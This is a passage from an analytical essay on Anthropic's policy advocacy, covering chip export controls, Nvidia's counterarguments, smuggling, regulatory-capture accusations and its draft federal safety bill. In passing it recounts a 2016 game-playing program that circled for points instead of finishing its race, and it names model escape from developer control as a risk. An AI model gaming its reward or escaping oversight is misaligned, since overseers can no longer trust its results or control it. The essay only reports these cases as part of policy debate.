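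In September 2025 Anthropic, whose terms of service already barred customers in China, extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic did this because Chinese companies had been getting access to American models through foreign subsidiaries while still subject to laws that can force them to share data and work with the Chinese military. He said Anthropic also didn't want its models to help Chinese AI products win customers around the world. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Chhabra said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier developer had adopted such a ban, and he asked the government to consider restricting this access across the industry.

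In his testimony on 2 December 2025, Chhabra mainly argued against selling China better chips. The administration had refused to allow exports of Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, and he wanted it to block the H200 as well. The H200 has the H100's processing speed with more and faster memory, so it is good for training models as well as for generating text. He predicted that if AI kept advancing, people would come to see looser controls as just as big a mistake as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He also called for tighter limits on chipmaking tools, arguing that a country can use up a stockpile of chips but can keep making more if it has a full set of machines.

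Chhabra, who had been a senior technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, told the senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or fast enough.

Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that officials would consider licences case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," Amodei said at Davos that month, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Nvidia was by then a major investor in Anthropic (Semafor, 2026).

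### Congress, overseas data centres and Claude

Some members of Congress wanted to take part of the decision away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2. Reuters reported that shortly before the vote, Sacks had endorsed a post on X that presented the bill as the work of Amodei and former Democratic officials. One company's lobbying is not enough to explain the committee's margin. The Washington Sun reported that on 3 December 2026 Congress was still considering stricter chip controls, this time in the annual defence bill, and that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval.

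The administration itself has acted on remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips. Chhabra had asked for this loophole to be closed. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that go to data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is close to what Anthropic wanted, but no public record shows that its advocacy produced the rule, and many others wanted it too. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, complained about Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

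The June controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on the same kind of power. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's order covered even foreigners living in the US, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. About three weeks later, the department lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

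Anthropic had itself asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" in March 2025, and Chhabra had wanted to limit Chinese companies' access. The June order was far broader than either proposal because it treated a British customer or a Canadian engineer in San Francisco much like a Chinese one.

### Nvidia's case

Nvidia is the most powerful opponent of Anthropic's position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that if American companies can't sell to China, Huawei gets a huge protected market. He says Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips, cut its costs and spread its technical standards, and then compete abroad. In May 2025 Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and said it was effectively closed to American industry. He told House lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that the US must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's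 Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

Huang's other argument is about influence. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he argued that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. He had said in October that many of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that anyone who cares about AI safety must talk to them, as Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*. Nvidia has also argued that China's armed forces are unlikely to depend on American technology.

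Chhabra also used 5G as a warning, but drew the opposite lesson. He said foreign companies filled the gaps in China's technology until its own firms were strong enough to push them out. In both accounts, Beijing wants Chinese suppliers to win in the end. They differ over whether American sales would slow that down or help it happen.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, sides with Nvidia, though he does not sell chips. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that the controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so create the rival that Washington fears. He also thinks the controls can work only by covering more and more of the digital economy. Anthropic's own requests support this second point, since they began with chips and chipmaking tools and later extended to small orders in third countries, rented computing, foreign subsidiaries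 and distillation.

### Smuggling

In its comments on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in a prosthetic baby bump and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics this way. Both incidents happened, but they were poor examples of AI chip smuggling because press accounts describe ordinary computer processors and graphics cards. Nvidia ignored Anthropic's better evidence, documented cases involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

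Later evidence favours Anthropic. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is very wide, but the median is nearly three times the 51,000 chips in the loophole described above.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials are investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant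 to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

The senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which has no bearing on whether the controls are wise. His admission doesn't really bear on that either, because smuggling shows both that Chinese buyers badly want the chips, as Anthropic says, and that the controls fail to keep some chips out of China, as their critics say.

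### Have the controls worked?

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones in early December. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. That is a small lead four years after the first broad chip controls, and it counts against Anthropic's 2025 promise to widen it. It doesn't contradict Amodei's narrower claim that China can't overtake the US, and it doesn't show how close China would be if it could buy any chips it wanted.

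Nvidia's prediction that exports would keep China dependent on its chips has problems too, because Beijing restricted H200 sales after Washington allowed them. EconoTimes reports that chips sold to customers in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, and that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling everything it had licences for. Anthropic had predicted in 2025 that exports would not divert China from its pursuit of self-reliance. But if few H200s reached China, the sales that Amodei compared to arming North Korea have so far done little of the damage he feared.

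The people who run Chinese labs are best placed to know whether chips are the constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Moonshot, which makes the model at the top of Raschka's Chinese ranking, has trained with chips in overseas data centres. It expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times in November. Chinese labs may exaggerate the shortage to get more help from Beijing, but they also have a reason to play it down, because their complaints give Washington an argument for keeping the controls.

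## Is Anthropic pursuing regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. People usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in his 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In that article, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He reasoned that a powerful industry would seek rules from the government instead of cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a rule can keep them out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

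Industries can also use rules to restrict a rival. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to the road in both cases, so road safety can't explain the difference.

ProMarket argues that Stigler overstated his case, and many rules do protect the public. Some of those rules still favour large firms. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug testing, which big companies can afford more easily than small ones (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). A company that backs a safety rule it can afford is therefore not necessarily engaged in regulatory capture. Better evidence of capture would be a rule that burdens rivals in ways its stated purpose can't explain,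 a regulator that depends on the company, or public arguments that the company doesn't believe.

### The row of October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark published a speech he had given in Berkeley, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures. The creatures stand for AI systems, which he thinks their makers grow more than design and don't fully understand. He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because these systems were starting to help build their successors.

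His policy request was mild by comparison. He wanted the public to demand that AI companies share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also expected a crisis and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", a kind of remark that makes opponents suspicious.

The next day David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found this "perplexing", according to The Decoder. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow, and that simple rules now could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power.

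The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his firm, Greylock, has a stake in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks answered that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. This differs from the accusation of regulatory capture because it concerns ideology rather than market share.

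Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Axios' *New AI battle* pointed out that he and other White House AI advisers themselves come from "monied tech interests." Investors like him may gain from lighter rules, just as Hoffman may gain if Anthropic does well. Neither man's interests are enough to determine whether the accusation is true.

### Startups and the state bills

On 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that hurting startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. The second argument is weaker because it applies to startups that build apps on Claude but not to those that train rival frontier models.

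The exemption is a good answer, though. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold. If complying with SB 53 cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just reached the threshold and about 0.07% for Anthropic. The law would burden the smaller company more, but hardly enough to keep it out of the market. Anthropic's biggest competitors are also well above the threshold.

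Anthropic benefited from the law, which mostly required what it was already doing and stopped less careful rivals from doing less. An exemption for small firms does not by itself rule out capture. Stigler found that American oil import quotas were proportionally about three times as generous to the smallest refineries as to the largest, and he still thought the quotas served the industry.

The worry about regulatory capture is more serious for Anthropic's later demands. A government that can block models has some control over who enters the market, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that Anthropic needs the industry's "effective oligopoly" to last unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. That gives Anthropic a plausible motive. But Anthropic makes some of the most capable models,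 so it would be among the first companies that such a power could hurt, as the June 2026 export order on its models showed.

Sacks's claim about the "state regulatory frenzy" doesn't fit the dates. There were about 600 state AI bills in 2024, the year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Anthropic's main intervention in 2024 was to ask California to weaken one of them. Sacks later called Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems "probably the most excessive" state law, according to CryptoRank's *Anthropic commits $20 million to counter OpenAI's political machine*. Anthropic did help secure the frontier safety laws in California and New York, but those are a small part of what the states have passed.

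### Does Anthropic believe its warnings?

Clark and Amodei were evidently worried about AI safety years before they had a company to protect. In December 2016, they wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program drove its boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, because hitting the same targets repeatedly earned more points. Clark recalled Amodei saying that the boat "explains the safety problem".

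Republican senator Bernie Moreno asked Amodei in October 2026 how he could invite Americans to invest in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). That's a fair question about why the company builds the technology at all, but predicting extinction would be an odd way to sell shares unless investors hear it mainly as a boast about the product's power. Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint. *What could be more topical on the EAF* criticizes Anthropic's leaders as too optimistic in public about controlling AI.

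A company can sincerely support a regulation and also benefit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was sinful and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Sleepy (2026), in *英伟达听证会背后* ("Behind the Nvidia hearing"), an article for the Chinese outlet Beating, calls Anthropic both a Baptist and a bootlegger. This description is better than Sacks's because it doesn't assume that anyone at Anthropic is lying.

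### Who gains from chip controls

Anthropic's interest in chip controls is clearer, because the controls hold back Chinese labs that compete with Claude, often with cheaper models. Sleepy adds that Anthropic buys many Nvidia chips and would like to pay less for them, and that Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, design competing chips. But the controls' effect on those shareholders is unclear, because Nvidia can sell the chips it can't sell in China elsewhere, including to customers that Amazon and Google want.

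Some of Anthropic's conduct has cost it money. If its ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it $200 million, that was about 3% of its annual revenue at the October 2025 rate. The ban also benefits Anthropic by making Claude harder for Chinese rivals to copy. On 18 November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra asked the Senate to keep Nvidia's H200 chip out of China.

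Sleepy also cites a new book by the journalist Kevin Roose, according to which Amodei and Clark wrote a memo in 2021 proposing limits on the sale of Nvidia chips to China and gave it to Ben Buchanan, a White House official. If so, Anthropic wanted the controls about two years before it released Claude, so protecting Claude from Chinese competition was probably not the original reason, though it may be a reason now.

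### The "Anthropic network"

In 2026 critics extended the accusation from the company to the people around it. A memo by a Trump political adviser, which circulated in the White House in September, linked Amodei and his sister Daniela to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has long funded AI safety work. The memo called these ties "The Anthropic knot" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism, and her brother denies being a member. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about organisations that warn of AI's dangers, and *Does Anthropic 'Own the Senate'?* (Becker, 2026) extended it to chip policy.

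Many of the links are real. Anthropic hired Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly from the Biden administration, and Buchanan became an adviser, as Albergotti reported. Kelly had run the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests models. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic in 2021, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

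But these links don't show who is directing whom. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* notes that a former Open Philanthropy employee leads the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI laws in Republican states and doesn't disclose its donors. The group says that it works with both parties and that the public wants such laws. A shared former employer is weak evidence that Anthropic is behind the group.

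Sleepy's argument relies partly on timing. Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren on 10 February 2026, and Warren then announced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Two days after the meeting, Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First Action. But Sleepy also reports that Warren and the Republican Jim Banks had already got a chip export measure through the Senate in October 2025, so she hardly needed Amodei to persuade her.

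A more worrying claim comes from Bass (2026), a commentator on X, who argues that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, can't judge Anthropic independently. He says METR's funding depends on Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, whose Anthropic shares he values at over $7.7 billion. If he is right about the funding, this is a serious conflict of interest, because a damning report could reduce the foundation's wealth. Bass also writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but the money he describes comes from a shareholder rather than Anthropic itself.

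### The opposite complaint

Anthropic has proposed letting AI companies pay their evaluators, in a draft federal bill that it shared with congressional offices and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and their payment could not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition may not be enough, because if companies can also choose their evaluators, they may not rehire a strict one.

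Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about another part of the draft. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

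In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that the company's business interests seemed to have outweighed its concern for safety.

The word "imminent" matters because a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as the wrong person can use it, but it may be impossible to show that an attack is imminent until somebody starts planning one. In June Anthropic had proposed letting the government act on a "significant" risk. The new wording is closer to its 2024 request that California wait, in most cases, until a catastrophe was imminent.

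Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a draft bill is a starting point for negotiation, and concluded that Anthropic would accept a compromise he considered unacceptable. He has a point, since lawmakers rarely make a bill tougher than its industry sponsor asked for. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

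Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal made a related complaint that month. In May, the White House's cyber office had drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that the plan became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected (Li, 2026, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*). If this is right, Anthropic resisted a mandatory scheme only weeks before publicly asking Congress for one, though it may have objected to the 135-day wait rather than the testing. The senators asked the administration to release its communications with the companies, which could show whether Anthropic objected and to what.

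The older complaint about SB 1047 is partly right. Anthropic did weaken the bill, and some of the bill's supporters suspected that self-interest was part of the reason the company didn't fully endorse it. Weaker enforcement would have suited Anthropic, but the company also asked for developers to share liability after a catastrophe, which would have exposed it to large lawsuits.

Critics also have a good case about Anthropic's March 2025 letter to the White House. A reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained that the recommendations were all about misuse and beating China, with nothing about AI going wrong by accident. Anthropic may have chosen arguments that the Trump administration would listen to, and by June 2026 it was asking for mandatory tests for loss of control. The omission also weakens Sacks's claim that Anthropic lobbies through fear, because a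 company doing that would probably not have left out its most frightening argument.

### How much of each charge holds up

Sacks was right that the rules Anthropic backed tended to suit it, but the evidence doesn't support his claims that it caused the wave of state bills or faked its fears. The people who describe a network have found real conflicts of interest, especially in who pays for evaluations, but no proof that Anthropic directs the network. The safety advocates have the best-documented case, because Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in its own letters and draft bill. They haven't shown that profit was the reason, and Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal counts against that explanation, since such a law would be a real burden on the company.
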